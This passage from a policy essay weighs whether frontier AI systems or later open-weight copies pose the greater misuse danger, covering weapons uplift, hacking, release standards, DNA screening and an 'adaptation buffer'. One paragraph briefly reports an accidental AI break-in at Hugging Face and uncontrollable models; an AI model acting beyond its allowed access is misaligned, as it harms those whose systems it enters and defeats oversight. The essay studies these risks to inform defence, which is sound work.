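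The remaining obstacles offer more protection against some weapons than others. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes an experiment in which two physicists designed plausible nuclear weapons using only published sources. Getting the nuclear material would have been much harder. For chemical and biological weapons, many of the starting materials are readily available, but the laboratory techniques can be difficult and sometimes dangerous. A model that could teach those techniques would therefore remove a more important obstacle than one that helped design a nuclear weapon.

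Large open models are also expensive to run. In April 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert guessed in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that a model on the scale of Mythos Preview would need about 100 high-end processors, at around $10,000 a day. On that estimate, few of the many people who could download such a model could afford to run it. The cost would keep out isolated amateurs but not a state or a well-funded criminal group.

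It might not keep amateurs out for long, because a company can run an open model for thousands of customers, as nudify sites do.

Frequent small harms are also weak evidence about rare large ones. Even if the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe had been 20% a year from 2024 through 2026, there would have been a 51% chance of seeing none. The absence of such a catastrophe so far therefore rules out only very high risks.

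A small charge put off many Grok users, but people who want to cause mass deaths are much rarer and probably more persistent, so minor obstacles are less likely to deter them.

Large-scale hacking is more like the misuse already documented, because stealing a company's data and disabling a hospital's computers take many of the same skills and neither needs a laboratory. The documented intrusions suggest that a much larger attack might also start with a frontier service. But AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so a model's success there doesn't show that it could bring down a well-protected target.

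Loss of control over an AI system is not misuse, since it does not require anyone to intend harm. It may well appear first inside a frontier company, as in the accidental break-in at Hugging Face, even if most misuse comes from open models. Toner excludes loss of control from the argument about misuse. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Pilz and colleagues warn that even if the first developer recognises a model as uncontrollable and never deploys it, others would eventually be able to build one as costs fall.

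### The lag as time to prepare

Toner objects to an indefinite ban on proliferation mainly because reproducing any particular capability keeps getting cheaper. Regulators can track frontier models by watching the largest computing clusters. But to keep everyone from getting a model that can help a novice to engineer smallpox, they would have to monitor more and smaller computers each year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under scrutiny.

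Toner proposes treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen defences. For hacking, this could mean helping infrastructure operators improve their security and building the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software. For biology, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, improving disease monitoring, stockpiling protective equipment and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and with better forecasts people can start preparing sooner.

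*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar case a year earlier. It argues that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more companies develop it, and that controls block beneficial uses along with harmful ones. Adaptation here means reducing the expected harm from a capability once it has spread to a given extent.

The buffer may be too short for some of these defences. Toner wrote that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a gaming computer within a couple of years. Lambert called a delay of six to 18 months "a total blessing", but AISI's July 2026 estimate for hacking was only four to seven months. In that time, a software company can fix a flaw, but a hospital may not install the fix, and nobody is likely to develop a universal flu vaccine. Toner accepts that the buffer might not prevent a catastrophe,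 especially if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive together.

Commey raises a different problem, that withholding a model may delay defenders more than attackers. In Commey's formal model, each group finds a substitute for the withheld model after a random time. The chance that a group still has none after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which it finds substitutes. The baseline rate is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders in general.

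After one year, sophisticated attackers would have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute, compared with 50% for defenders. But nearly all opportunistic attackers would still lack one, because they have few other ways to get such a model. These rates are assumptions rather than measurements, and Commey does not conclude that open release is better overall.

The same model can be used to judge a head start like Project Glasswing. Selected defenders must finish deploying their protection before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders complete this work at an average rate of μ per year and the release comes after τ years, the chance that they finish in time is:

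P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Assuming Commey's rate for sophisticated attackers and a nine-month window, defenders who need six months on average have about a 60% chance of finishing in time, while those who need two years on average have about a 23% chance. The window therefore helps a large software company much more than a small water utility, even if both get the model on the same day.

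Kapoor and Narayanan support building resilience but say it may not happen, because it requires legislatures, agencies and many private organisations to act together, and the US government often handles such coordination badly. Restricting a few AI companies is politically easier because a president can do much of it alone. They call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, since schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies also need help.

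### What each view implies for policy

The two views lead to different priorities, although they overlap:

| Measure | If the first frontier system is the main danger | If later proliferation is the main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Identify the developers to oversee | Give early warning of what will spread |
| Release decisions | Test before any deployment and protect the weights from theft | Before publishing weights, test the most dangerous version others could make |
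| Hosting platforms | A minor role | Check users and remove dangerous variants |
| Customer checks | AI services and cloud computing providers | Sellers of DNA, materials and equipment |
| Defences | In place before the first deployment | Built during the lag and maintained for years |

Compute thresholds are most useful for tracking frontier models. Toner makes the same point about export controls on chips, which can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips but cannot stop someone from stacking eight in a basement. Pilz and colleagues also suggest that large cloud companies verify their customers' identities, watch for suspicious activity and shut down models that are causing harm. These measures could still be worthwhile if most misuse came from small models, because loss of control may appear first in the largest ones.

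#### Release decisions

Developers disagree about what to compare a new open model with. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) judges OpenAI's gpt-oss by how much risk it added beyond existing open-weight models, which was small. A version deliberately made dangerous did significantly better than those models on one biology troubleshooting test and beat the human expert baseline on another biology test. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) instead sets an absolute standard, under which a developer must not release a model it cannot release safely.

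The two standards conflict once a dangerous open model exists. If developers consider only the risk that a new release adds, they can use one careless release to justify the next. Under the absolute standard, careful developers withhold their models while attackers use the one already released.

Tse and colleagues recommend intermediate options, such as staged release or downloads for approved users, when a model's risk is tolerable only with extra precautions. Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3, giving the model first to vetted security partners, then opening access more widely, and publishing the weights last. Tse and colleagues would also set the limits according to how much harm a society can absorb, so better defences could allow more open releases.

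#### Platforms and customers

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the sites that host them are among the few parties that can still check users. But people can upload modified copies without the original restrictions. Rescorla expects criminals to have little trouble getting capable models that are already public. Takedowns may deter casual users, but a group planning an attack needs only one copy.

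Checks on synthetic DNA customers work regardless of which AI model an attacker used. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With AI at that level, the estimate fell to 0.4% if frontier models had closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

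The published result combines these measures, so it doesn't show how much each one helps. Keeping weights closed can't help once an equally capable open model exists. Righetti also warns that future AI might help people get around DNA screening.

The experts also underestimated how soon AI would reach some of the abilities in the survey. Most expected AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The median expert thought this ability would raise the annual epidemic risk to 1.5%.

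#### Restrictions or defences

Kapoor and Narayanan warn that lasting restrictions would require governments to license models and control what research people can publish. The restrictions could still fail if one breakthrough made training much cheaper. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that limiting access could concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies, and divert money and political attention from fixing vulnerable systems.

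For hacking, Kapoor and Narayanan find some reassurance in earlier tools that search software for flaws automatically. These tools have long been faster than people and free to download, yet they became a core part of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. But Rescorla thinks AI currently favours attackers and may do so for some time.

Defences outside the model are the safer investment when nobody knows which period is more dangerous, because DNA screening and faster software patching can stop attacks whether they use a hosted model or a downloaded one.
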